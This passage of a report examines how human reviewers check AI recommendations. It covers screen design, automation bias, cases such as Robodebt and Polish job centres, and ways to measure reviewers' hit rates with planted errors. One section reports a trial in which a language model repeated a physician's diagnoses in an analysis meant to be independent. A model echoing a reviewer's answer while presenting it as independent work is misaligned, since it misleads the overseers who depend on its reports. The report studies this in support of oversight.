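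The extra time was modest. Cases took an average of 631 seconds with the AI first and 688 with the physician first, a difference that could be due to chance. After the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions, the difference grew to 92 seconds and was statistically significant. About 95 per cent of physicians in each group said they would use the tool in their daily work. But all six excluded physicians were in the group that had to answer first, and some of them had pasted in the case without their own answer. Software that withholds the recommendation until the reviewer saves a judgement would prevent this.

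The trial also showed that a language model can repeat the reviewer's answer if it sees that answer first. When the physician went first, the AI's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48 per cent of sampled cases, compared with 3 per cent when the AI went first. The benefits office should have its model produce the recommendation before the reviewer starts and keep it unchanged.

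### Showing uncertainty

A reviewer with limited time can examine doubtful recommendations more closely if the screen identifies them. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 72 physicians trained in AI. The physicians diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each case. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, though the true benefit could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

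The ratings in this trial came from three language models of different families, not from ChatGPT's confidence in its own answers. If an office based its traffic light on its own model's confidence, the light could be green for the very errors the model makes with high confidence, such as the refusals of seasonal workers. Reviewers can read a colour in a moment, so most of the added time and money goes into running the extra models on every application and checking that their ratings are accurate.

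Rajpurkar's results suggest that reviewers should sometimes see no recommendation at all. Advice helped most when the clinician was unsure and the AI was confident, while uncertain advice made clinicians perform worse. He proposes that the AI read the cases it is confident about and that clinicians handle the rest, seeing its advice only when they are unsure. Letting the AI handle cases alone is routing, with the legal consequences that follow when no person takes part. But an office could still offer the recommendation only to reviewers who mark a case as doubtful.

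### Showing evidence against the recommendation

A screen can also show the strongest evidence for the opposite result. If the model recommends refusal, the reviewer would see the facts that favour a grant next to those that favour refusal.

This differs from listing alternatives, which worked badly in the radiology experiment. When GPT-4's first choice was wrong, radiologists who saw its list of five diagnoses still chose the first one in 63 to 80 per cent of cases, more than twice as often as those who saw a single diagnosis. The list may have looked like a thorough comparison that had already been done. It included a justification for each diagnosis but was not required to include any reason to doubt the first.

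Everett and colleagues' tool came closer to showing contrary evidence. It compared the physician's and the AI's diagnoses in a table, with brief notes on the evidence for and against each. The physicians did well and liked the tool, but the trial did not test the table separately from the rest of the tool.

More material takes longer to read. GPT-4's lists of diagnoses averaged 209 words, compared with 63 for its plain answers, which adds about 35 seconds at an ordinary reading speed. In the British mammography study, readers took 34 seconds over images with four or more AI marks and 25 seconds over images with none, although the heavily marked images may also have been harder. The benefits office should probably show reviewers the one or two facts that most count against a recommendation and leave the rest in the file.

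### The effort of agreeing and overriding

When reviewers must write a reason to override the AI but not to agree with it, agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes several minutes. This gives a tired reviewer with a mild doubt a good reason to ignore it. Many offices would still think the requirement sensible, since an override departs from the normal process.

Requiring a reason for agreement as well as for an override removes this difference. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy* reports Dratsch's suggestion that people are less prone to automation bias when they feel accountable for their decisions, but his experiment did not test this. The office should also avoid making overrides easier than agreement, since an override can be wrong too.

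Reviewers might resent having to justify every easy case. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave small groups of computer scientists and psychologists 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers. Participants often checked every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about focusing on borderline cases or on the kinds of mistake the AI was likely to make.

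A specific question is therefore better than an empty box marked "reasons", which reviewers would soon fill with a stock phrase. The office could ask which document establishes the applicant's income. It could also tell reviewers when to override, for example whenever a payslip contradicts the model's figure. The professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment asked for clearer guidance of this kind.

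### One refusal on two screens

Suppose the benefit is for people earning less than €1,400 a month, and the rules count wages in the month the person earned them. An applicant earns €1,100 a month. Her employer pays her March wages late, on 2 April, and her April wages on 30 April. The model adds the two payments together, calculates her April income as €2,200 and recommends refusal.

The first version of the screen shows a red banner, "Refuse, 96% confidence", above the explanation "Income €2,200, limit €1,400". The "Confirm" button is already highlighted. A small link lower down opens the override form, which requires a reason code, a written justification and a supervisor's approval. The payslips and the applicant's letter are in another program.

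Everything on this screen is accurate. Her account did receive €2,200 in April, that amount is above the limit, and the model's confidence is as stated. A reviewer who only checks the arithmetic will approve the refusal. One who finds the payslips may need five minutes to discover the error and another six to complete the form, but the office allows nine minutes for the whole application.

The redesigned screen takes the reviewer through the case in a different order:

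1. The file opens without a recommendation. It shows the payslips, the dated bank payments, the applicant's letter and the rule on income. The reviewer enters her April income and chooses "grant", "refuse" or "need more information", which lets them contact her or her employer.
2. After the reviewer saves this judgement, the model's recommendation appears. The reviewer's figure of €1,100 is next to the model's €2,200, with the dates of the two payments the model added together.
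3. The screen shows the main evidence against refusal, which is that no wages arrived in March. Instead of the model's own confidence, it gives the share of similar refusals that the office's past checks found to be wrong.
4. "Grant" and "refuse" are buttons of the same size, and neither is highlighted. For either one, the reviewer selects the document that settles the question and writes a sentence about it.

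The third step works only if somebody already knows that late wages cause errors, in which case the office should also correct the model. The first step can catch mistakes nobody has anticipated. But if the reviewer also adds up the two April payments, the figures will match and both will be wrong.

If judging first took an extra 92 seconds, as it did for the physicians, and giving a reason took a minute, the new screen would use about 42 of the office's 150 weekly hours for all 1,000 applications, or about 13 for only the 300 routed ones.

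## Giving the reviewer authority, skill, time and reasons to disagree

A better screen can help the benefits office's reviewers notice a wrong recommendation, but whether they change it depends largely on their employer. Reviewers may let the recommendation stand if they expect trouble from a manager, have another 40 files to finish that day, or no longer trust their own judgement because they rarely use it.

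### Polish job centres

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a simple scoring program to sort unemployed people into three categories. The program used the answers to 24 questions, eight filled in from existing records and 16 by an adviser during an interview. People in the second category could apply for the widest range of help. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that about a third of the unemployed were in the third category, and that job centres had nothing to offer most of them. The scheme gave people no way to appeal their category, so the adviser's power to change it was an important safeguard.

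Advisers rarely used this power. In the ministry's early figures, 49.3 per cent of them had changed a category at least once, but they had changed only 0.58 per cent of all cases. Satisfaction with the program does not explain the low rate. In a government evaluation cited in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, 44 per cent of job centres called the program useless in their daily work and 80 per cent wanted it changed.

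An adviser who disagreed with the program had to type a justification, while one who accepted a wrong category didn't have to explain anything. The software also displayed a warning that it recorded every change, and the ministry could inspect these records. According to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. AlgorithmWatch reports that advisers feared their supervisors' reaction if anyone later questioned a change.

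Advisers also had very little time. In 2014 there were 234 unemployed people for each adviser, and in December the average interview took 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the adviser had to fill in. Because there were so many causes, the Polish figures cannot show how much difference removing just one would have made.

The override rate also understates the advisers' influence, because they could change the result by choosing which answers to enter. The program offered 22 reasons why someone might struggle to find work, but homelessness was not one of them, so some advisers ticked "too much competition" or "health restrictions" instead. Others made sure a homeless person ended up in the third category whatever the score. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, describe such workarounds as invisible discretion. An organisation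 that discourages open overrides may therefore get hidden ones, which nobody can check and which may harm the person concerned.

### Written authority and protection from penalties

The benefits office should put in writing which results a reviewer can change alone, and make clear that a local manager may not forbid those changes. Requiring a supervisor's approval for every override would remove much of this authority.

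The office also has to say what counts as a good reason to disagree with the algorithm. In an example from the AP, an interviewer thinks a job applicant lacks leadership qualities, but begins to doubt this after learning that an algorithm scored the applicant's cover letter 9. The interviewer's impression may rest on better evidence than the score, even though it is harder to put into words. A benefits reviewer can give reasons more easily, because most of them come from the rules on income and residence.

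Written authority to override the system will not help much if reviewers expect to suffer for using it. The EDPS points out that people may leave a result unchanged because they fear the consequences if the system later proves right. The office should therefore treat an honest mistake the same way whether the reviewer agreed with the model or overrode it. It should also check some decisions where the reviewer agreed with the model, so that reviewers don't attract attention only when they override it. EU law already forbids platform companies from punishing staff who override their systems, but a benefits office would have to adopt such a rule itself.

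The EDPS supports these recommended measures with cases such as Poland's, but cites no trial in which protecting reviewers led them to correct more errors. There is better evidence that the workplace affects how staff use these systems. *How Context Matters*, a later article on the Polish system, combined several research methods and found that policy, the organisation, professionalism and technology all shaped what advisers did. Automation bias is therefore only part of the explanation when staff rarely disagree with a system.

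### Robodebt and the pressure for volume

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how a demand for volume can weaken or remove human review. For years before the scheme began, officials had compared tax records with welfare recipients' declared incomes and manually reviewed only the mismatches most likely to involve an overpayment, about 20,000 a year. By Christmas 2016, the government was sending more than 20,000 automated notices a week, according to the Australian legal magazine LSJ. The aim was to raise as many debts in a week as the department usually raised in a year, and ACS's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare* reports that the government took people out of the process to achieve this.

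*Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview from Australia's financial regulator, APRA, explains that the scheme relied heavily on "income averaging". Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits. Averaging spreads that income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, so they appear to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight even while they claimed. An official who looked at the payslips would see that the wages stopped in June. The government did not stop raising debts based solely on averaging until November 2019.

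Accounts differ on what staff reviewed. The EDPS blames performance targets for employees' failure to check many of the notices properly. The Royal Commission, the official inquiry that reported in 2023, concluded that the automation used at the outset, "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did", as quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. Services Australia, which now runs the country's welfare payments, says the scheme began as a pilot in early 2015 and went through several versions, so both accounts may be right about different periods. But the automated scheme had largely replaced the manual check that used to come before a debt, so officials were not examining each of the 20,000 weekly notices, even hastily.

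If reviewers no longer open the case files, the organisation has to get them doing so again before it can improve their reviews. If they do open the files, managers have to stop rewarding them only for the number of cases they close. Under that kind of target, a benefits reviewer who spends an hour finding out that an employer paid wages late looks half as productive as a colleague who approves two refusals in the same hour. The office could instead count the hour as work done, whatever the reviewer decides.

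### Refusing claims in 1.2 seconds

In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported, based on internal documents, that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software picked out claims in which the treatment did not match a diagnosis that Cigna accepted for it, and the doctors signed the refusals in batches. At that speed, 300,000 refusals take about 100 hours, less than the benefits office spends on 1,000 applications.

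Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that the process speeds up payment for routine claims, that the software only matches codes and doesn't use AI, and that nobody goes without care because the review takes place after treatment. The last point matters, although patients may still have to pay for treatment they have already had. The doctors' role is equally small whether or not the software uses AI. A doctor's signature adds nothing if the only question is whether two codes match. Deciding whether a patient needed the treatment would require opening the file, which takes longer than 1.2 seconds.

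A caseload ceiling would prevent this. If a careful review takes half an hour on average, the benefits office's five reviewers can each handle 60 files a week, or 300 in total. The office also has to decide in advance what to do with the 301st file. It could wait until next week or go to a temporary reviewer, but if the office adds it to a current reviewer's pile, the ceiling has no effect.

The EDPS recommends giving reviewers enough time and says the right amount depends on the task. Research on time pressure supports this but does not provide a number that every office could use. A minimum time per file would be easier to enforce than a ceiling, but a reviewer could meet it by leaving the file open without working on it.

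### Whose interests the reviewer serves

Some reviewers have time and authority but use them mainly to serve their employer, so they lack what Sterz and colleagues call "fitting intentions". The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) explored this in a study of 1,411 hiring and lending professionals, who followed a discriminatory model as often as a fair one.

The applicants in that experiment were real people. Gaudeul and colleagues had first asked 528 Italians and Germans to add up numbers for five minutes and to decide how much of a loan to repay. Each professional then saw 12 pairs of these applicants and chose one from each pair. Recruiters earned more if the person they hired had done more sums, and bankers earned more if their borrower had repaid more.

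Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the fair model, they no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans. The other model favoured men and Germans, and the professionals who used it discriminated against women and Italians.

Participants did not follow either model blindly. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a computer's advice, rather than automation bias. Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following the advice, whichever model they had. A high override rate therefore does not rule out discrimination, because people can reject much of a biased system's advice and still be influenced by the rest.

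The study is also known for its finding that professionals put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The EDPS repeats this, as does the JRC's own summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025). The finding comes from interviews and workshops with 13 volunteers from the experiment, not from the choices of all 1,411 participants. The volunteers thought their role was to represent their employer's perspective, and they expressed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. The sample is too small to establish how common this attitude is, though it would be surprising if it were rare among employees.

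The AP describes a case in which such loyalty would defeat the purpose of review. A firm that assesses claims for insurers tells both the designers of its algorithm and its human assessors not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often. The assessors can change any result, but they have the same instruction as the algorithm's designers, so they have no reason to correct its bias.

The benefits office should therefore tell reviewers in writing that a correct grant is as good a result as a correct refusal, and should not give them a savings target. The EU Policy Lab also recommends showing decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. The experiment did not test either measure.

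### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Reviewers also need to be good at the work they are checking, and automation can make that harder. Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft.

Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the parts they could not automate. These parts are often the hardest and may have little in common. The operator also has to check a machine that does the job better, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". An operator who cannot follow the machine's calculations can only judge whether its results look acceptable.

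The operator must also take over when the machine fails, which requires skills that fade without practice. Since something has already gone wrong by then, the operator may need to be more skilled than before automation. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may require the greatest investment in training.

The EDPS gives the example of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice on the sensors interrupted the airspeed readings, and the autopilot disengaged. The pilots did not recognise that the aircraft had stalled, and investigators found they lacked the training to handle such a situation manually.

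A benefits reviewer is better placed than Bainbridge's operator, because the decision can wait and the reviewer can recalculate the income from the payslips. But Bainbridge's point about practice still applies. An experienced official who mostly confirms recommendations may forget how to assess an unusual household's claim, and a new official may never learn how.

### Whether doctors lose their skill

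Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for such a loss in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Four Polish centres had introduced software that marks possible growths on the video during a bowel examination. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of patients before and 22.4 per cent after.

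This drop is large and unlikely to be due to chance. But the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that colonoscopies had risen from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Tired doctors might have missed more growths even if they had never used the software. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill.

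The study is also relevant to the usual remedy, regular practice without AI. After the centres introduced the software, they still carried out 648 of the 1,382 examinations without it, so doctors had plenty of unaided practice, but their detection rate fell anyway. Either that much practice was not enough, or AI did not cause most of the fall.

Regular unaided practice is therefore a sensible precaution, though its effect is uncertain. The benefits office could give each reviewer three of their 60 weekly files without a recommendation, and have a colleague decide the same files separately. This would add little work, because somebody has to decide these applications anyway. The redesigned screen, where reviewers enter their own judgement first, also offers some practice, but they may make less effort when they know a recommendation will follow.

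### Training on the system's known errors

The EDPS asks for training that does more than explain how a system works and warn staff not to trust it too much. The training should also include examples of the system's actual failures and instructions on how to respond to the common ones. The EDPS cites an experiment on process control in which people who had experienced automation failures during training were less prone to automation bias. Of the measures discussed here, training on failures has the most direct experimental support, though supervising a simulated plant is rather different from reading a benefits file.

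AI errors can still mislead people who have had general training. The physicians in Pakistan had all taken a course on AI, but they reasoned worse when ChatGPT's advice contained errors. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether they would have done even worse without the course.

The benefits office could train reviewers on its own past mistakes, such as the refusals caused by late wages or seasonal work. It could mix these files with correctly decided ones and let trainees work through them before learning which recommendations were wrong. If every practice file contained an error, trainees would learn to override the model by reflex. The office should also update the files whenever the provider changes the model, or staff will keep looking for errors the model no longer makes.

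### Oversight as a job

All this assumes that someone will want to do the work for years. Faas and colleagues asked 12 graders to check an AI's marking, and after only 20 minutes some of them felt bored, tired or useless. One participant who looked for marking errors that would make a student fail had a better time, because this goal seemed worthwhile.

Another participant focused on answers the AI had given full marks, since this seemed the most efficient way to find mistakes, but felt bad about taking points away from students. Benefits reviewers could have the same difficulty when the model wrongly recommends granting an application. They may find it much easier to overturn a recommended refusal than a recommended grant, so the office cannot assume they will check for both kinds of error equally well.

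Participants in four workshops designed screens to make the job more bearable. They wanted to know exactly what they were responsible for, where the AI was weak and what difference their corrections made. They also wanted contact with other graders, and one group added a "Board of Shame" for sharing odd answers. Some groups wanted the AI to behave like a colleague, but Faas and colleagues warn that this may increase bias.

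From these ideas and research on job satisfaction, Faas and colleagues derived twelve points for designers to consider. The workshops explored what people wanted but did not test whether the new screens would help them catch more errors. Two groups proposed leaving out the button for accepting each result, so that graders would stop re-marking every answer and look only for mistakes. This would cause a legal problem for the benefits office, which needs a human decision on every application.

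## Measuring whether human review catches errors

The benefits office's reviewers may have a good screen, half an hour per file and full authority to disagree with the model, and still miss most of its mistakes. Asking them whether they check carefully won't show how many they miss. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a survey in which 84 per cent of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs, and 67 per cent reported significant checking. These figures don't measure how many errors the checks find. To measure that, the office has to know the right answer for at least some files and compare it with the reviewers' decisions.

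### Hits, false overrides and sensitivity

Signal detection theory describes how people detect something when the evidence is unclear. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply it to human oversight of AI in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*. They separate sensitivity, which is how well a reviewer can tell wrong outputs from right ones, from response bias, which is how readily the reviewer reports an error given the same evidence. Response bias amounts to a threshold, with some reviewers overriding an output on mild doubt and others only when nearly certain.

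The office can calculate both from the hit rate, H, and the false override rate, F, which is the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer wrongly changes. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A proportion of 0.5 is at 0, 0.70 is at 0.52 and 0.05 is at −1.64. A reviewer who overrides right and wrong recommendations equally often has a d′ of 0.

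The office's routing rule sends reviewers 300 applications a week, 45 of them with a wrong recommendation. Suppose a careful team corrects 70 per cent of the wrong recommendations and changes 5 per cent of the right ones, a less favourable assumption than the earlier 2 per cent. The table compares this team with one that overrides at random and with one that is equally good at telling wrong recommendations from right ones but much more willing to override. The figures are rounded, so they don't always add up exactly.

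| | Careful | Random | Suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 70% | 15% | 90% |
| False override rate | 5% | 15% | 19% |
| Override rate | 15% | 15% | 29% |
| d′ | 2.2 | 0 | 2.2 |
| Errors corrected | 31 | 7 | 41 |
| New errors | 13 | 38 | 48 |
| Wrong decisions left | 26 | 76 | 52 |

Without any review, 45 decisions would be wrong. The suspicious team corrects the most errors, so an office that judged its reviewers by hit rate alone would rank this team first. But after the team's review, more than 45 decisions are wrong.

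The best threshold depends on how common errors are and how much harm each kind of mistake does, and *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a formula for it. If all mistakes are equally harmful, a reviewer should override only when the evidence is at least 5.7 times as likely to appear with a wrong recommendation as with a right one, because right recommendations outnumber wrong ones by 255 to 45. If missing an error did four times as much harm as making a new one, the ratio would fall to 1.4, and the suspicious team would do about as well as the careful one. The office therefore has to decide how harmful each mistake is before it can choose a threshold, and it may want a lower one for recommended refusals than for recommended grants.

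### What an override rate can show

The careful and random teams have the same override rate, so that rate alone cannot show whether reviewers are doing their job well. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes the related point that the usual measures, accuracy and agreement with the AI, can miss a change in how much evidence people require.

The override rate alone doesn't show whether reviewers are catching errors. Careful reviewers may rarely override an accurate model because it needs few corrections, and frequent overrides can make decisions worse. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants judged whether statements were truthful with the help of a model that was right 90 per cent of the time. They overrode it so often that their own accuracy was only 76 per cent.

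An override rate is more informative when the office has a fair estimate of how often the model is wrong. If reviewers changed only six of the 300 recommendations, they corrected at most six of the 45 errors, or 13 per cent. If they changed 120, at least 75 of those changes were mistakes. A rate between these extremes doesn't prove much, although a sudden fall from 15 to 5 per cent would be a good reason to find out what had changed.

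The office also has to say which decisions its override rate covers, because the careful team's 44 overrides are 15 per cent of the routed applications but about 4 per cent of all 1,000.

### Planted errors and the airport precedent

The most direct way to measure the hit rate is to put known errors among the real files and count how many the reviewers correct. Airports have long done this with threat image projection, which inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. When the security officer responds, the system reveals whether the image contained a planted threat and records the result.

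Under EU rules, officers at many airports who fall below a minimum hit rate for planted threats must take remedial training and pass a test before they resume screening (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, 2022). Officers at the European airport in the study found 88 per cent of the planted threats.

That figure may overstate the officers' skill, because some planted images look fake. An officer who learns to spot the fakes can score well without being good at finding real weapons. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 officers to rate 600 planted images. By these ratings, 34 per cent of the images had a visible flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or showed an unrealistic scene, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The problem was much more common when the system projected the threat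 onto loose items in a tray (65 per cent) than onto a bag (8 per cent).

A benefits office can test its reviewers with its own past mistakes. It could take a refusal that later proved wrong, change the applicant's name and dates, and return the file to the queue with the original recommendation. The software must remove the file before any letter or payment goes out. Reviewers should know that the office plants errors, but not which files contain them. A planted error should count as found only if the reviewer corrects the result, since a vague note of doubt would not have helped a real applicant.

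Planting past mistakes in a test is likely to overstate how many errors reviewers catch in practice, because somebody has already found those mistakes, and errors that nobody noticed are probably harder to find. The proportion caught depends heavily on how difficult the errors are to spot. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had deliberately changed some of the ratings. The experts caught 29 per cent of the errors that were two points off and 55 per cent of those four points off. Overall, they caught 44 per cent of the errors and wrongly disputed 10 per cent of the correct ratings.

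Physicians did worse in a study by Biro and colleagues, described in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026). The physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. They missed omissions about as often as false statements. The benefits office should therefore plant files in which the model left out a fact, such as a child in the household, as well as files in which it got a figure wrong.

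### How many planted errors are enough

Suppose the office plants 50 errors and the reviewers find 35. The measured hit rate is 70 per cent, but chance could have made it higher or lower than the true rate. The 95 per cent interval runs from about 56 to 81 per cent, so the reviewers could plausibly be correcting from 25 to 36 of the 45 real errors each week. The office would need to plant about four times as many errors to halve the width of that interval.

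A test with fifty planted errors is large enough to show whether reviewers are catching errors or just approving what the AI produces, but too small to rank individual reviewers. If five reviewers each see ten of the errors and one finds seven, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that reviewer's detection rate runs from about 40 to 89 per cent. An office should use such results to decide whom to help, and be slow to punish anyone for them.

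Small numbers also cause trouble for d′, because a reviewer who finds every planted error has a hit rate of 1, for which z is infinite. The usual remedy, according to *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, is to add 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of planted errors, so ten out of ten becomes 10.5 out of 11, or about 95 per cent. The office makes the same adjustment to the false overrides.

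### Why people miss rare errors

People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, describe an artificial baggage-screening task in which the share of missed targets rose fourfold when targets appeared in 1 per cent of images instead of half.

Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed experiments in which students sorted images of blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When only one image in ten showed a cancerous cell, the students missed an average of 51.1 per cent of the cancerous cells. Most studies of how people miss rare cases use images, and reading a benefits file is a different task. Checking identity cards is a closer parallel. Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson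 (2021), in *When experience does not promote expertise*, report that even security professionals fail to detect fake cards when these are rare.

The main cause seems to be that reviewers raise their threshold for objecting. Someone who has seen 50 good files in a row expects another and wants stronger evidence before objecting. Chen and Howe note that studies consistently find this shift but differ on whether people also become less able to tell good files from bad ones. Some of the shift is reasonable. If only ten of the 300 recommendations were wrong, right ones would outnumber wrong ones by 29 to 1, and overriding on a mild doubt would usually be a mistake. The shift stops being reasonable when a missed error does far more harm than an unnecessary override.

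A better model can therefore make its reviewers worse at catching the errors that remain. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, a mock model drew boxes around supposed targets in an image. As the boxes became more accurate, participants did better overall but were more likely to accept a box around the wrong item. The benefits office should measure the hit rate again each time it improves its model, rather than assume the rate is still 70 per cent.

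The prevalence effect also distorts the test. If the office planted all 50 errors in one week, 95 of the 350 files would have a wrong recommendation, or 27 per cent instead of 15. Reviewers would soon notice that errors were more common and become more suspicious, so the test would overstate the share of errors they catch in an ordinary week. Planting five errors a week for ten weeks would raise the share of wrong recommendations only to about 16 per cent and take up two and a half of the 150 hours each week.

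Planted errors can also keep reviewers alert, which an office might want. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for rare letters on a screen and added extra trials that always contained a target and were followed by feedback. In one experiment this raised the share of targets students found in the ordinary trials from 68 to 76 per cent, with no clear increase in false alarms. But when the extra trials contained only one of two possible letters, the students got no better at finding the other. Reviewers whose planted errors all involve late wages may therefore get better at spotting only that kind of error.

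It is less certain that such practice makes people more discerning. Chen and Howe compared observers searching alone with many planted targets to pairs searching without them. In their more realistic experiment, planting raised both hits and false alarms, while the ability to tell targets from non-targets stayed about the same. The office should therefore check that a higher hit rate doesn't come with a higher false override rate.

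### Second reviews and decisions without the model

Planted errors test only whether reviewers catch the kinds of mistakes that someone thought to plant. To measure false overrides and find unexpected mistakes, the office needs a blind second review of real files, in which another official decides the case without seeing the recommendation or the first reviewer's decision. Reviewing 30 of the 300 routed files this way would take 15 hours a week.

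The second official can be wrong too. *Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews* reports an error rate of 10.76 per cent across 329,332 decisions about which studies to include in medical reviews. If the office's second reviewers erred in a tenth of cases, they would get three of the 30 files wrong, about as many as the first reviewers, whose final decisions are wrong in about 9 per cent of routed cases. Around half of the disagreements would then come from the second reviewer's errors, so a third person has to settle them. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* cites a similar result from hospitals, where nearly half of the discrepancies between an AI and human staff were human errors.

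Agreement between reviewers doesn't prove that a decision is correct either, because two people tend to miss the same things. Taking a majority vote can even increase the share of errors missed. Epping and colleagues found that when individual students missed more than half of the rare cancerous cells, groups of seven missed an even larger share. If most reviewers overlook an error, adding similar reviewers won't correct it, and the office may discover it only when an applicant sends in new evidence.

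The random sample of the 700 unrouted applications should get a blind review too. With 15 wrong recommendations among the 700, a weekly sample of 50 would usually turn up only about one, but it covers errors that no flag will reveal. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated the effect of combining flagged and ordinary reviews for the American food benefit SNAP. When AI flagged only 60 per cent of the errors it could detect, 17 jurisdictions reached the target for payment errors by reviewing flagged cases alone, and 25 did so when staff also carried out ordinary reviews. When it flagged all the detectable errors, these numbers rose only to 21 and 27, because the AI could not detect some types of error.

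The office can also compare the team's decisions with those of reviewers who never see a recommendation. The model is right about 255 of the 300 routed applications, or 85 per cent, and the careful team's final decisions are right in 91 per cent. If the same people would have reached 94 per cent without the model, its recommendations are making their decisions less accurate on the files where the office most needs human judgement, even though the team still does better than the model alone.

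*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions that the researchers passed to people because an AI had low confidence in its answers. The AI was wrong on 76 of them. Showing people its two most likely answers helped when the AI was right but brought no meaningful gain when it was wrong. When people saw the AI's output directly, they adopted its wrong answers more often than not. By contrast, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) found that an AI assistant made reviewers faster and 5.3 percentage points more accurate at reviewing default judgments, which a court gives when a defendant doesn't respond.

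The office can run its own comparison by withholding the model's recommendation from a random selection of files. These could be the three files a week that each reviewer decides without the model as practice, which would supply 150 files in ten weeks. Reviewers would not need to decide any file twice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes how to estimate the influence of right and wrong advice by comparing people who received it with a control group who did not.

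### Error rates by group

An overall hit rate of 70 per cent can hide a much lower rate for one group. Suppose 100 of the routed applications come from seasonal workers and 20 of these have wrong recommendations, while the other 200 applications have 25. Reviewers correct ten of the 20 errors affecting seasonal workers and 21 of the 25 affecting everyone else. They have corrected 31 of 45 errors, or about 70 per cent, but the hit rate is 50 per cent for seasonal workers and 84 per cent for everyone else. One week's figures could differ this much by chance, so the office would need to combine several weeks of figures before drawing a conclusion.

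No reviewer could see this from a single file. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) therefore give the job of monitoring fairness between groups to people who examine many decisions over days or weeks. Langer, Baum and Schlicker point out that these people first have to choose a standard of fairness. Equal hit rates can still leave unequal outcomes. The model makes more mistakes about seasonal workers, so if reviewers corrected 70 per cent of the errors in both groups, six in every 100 seasonal workers would still have an uncorrected error, compared with about four in every 100 other applicants. To make outcomes equal, an office would have to improve the model or review seasonal workers' files more thoroughly.

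An evaluation of human review should count wrong refusals and wrong grants separately for each group, and include the errors that reviewers introduce. In a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen, described in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), participants decided pretrial cases with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity.

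### The EDPS checklist

In May 2026 the EDPS turned its earlier analysis of human oversight into a list of practical controls, the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*. EU institutions can use it to assess themselves, and DLA Piper considers it useful well beyond them. The EDPS says it is not a formal test of compliance. Many of its items concern training, authority and screen design. The table shows the items most relevant to measurement, with the evidence the benefits office could keep for each.

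| What the EDPS looks for | What the benefits office could keep |
|---|---|
| Indicators such as the error detection rate and override frequency, which management reviews | Hit and false override rates, with the counts behind them |
| A record and analysis of every override | The reason for each override and whether a later check upheld it |
| Regular planted anomalies, with the accuracy and speed of the response | The type of each planted error, the date and the result |
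| Periodic tests of staff without the system | Decisions on files with no recommendation, and their error rate |
| A sample of decision logs, for example 10 per cent, with both positive and negative outcomes | Blind second decisions on grants and refusals |
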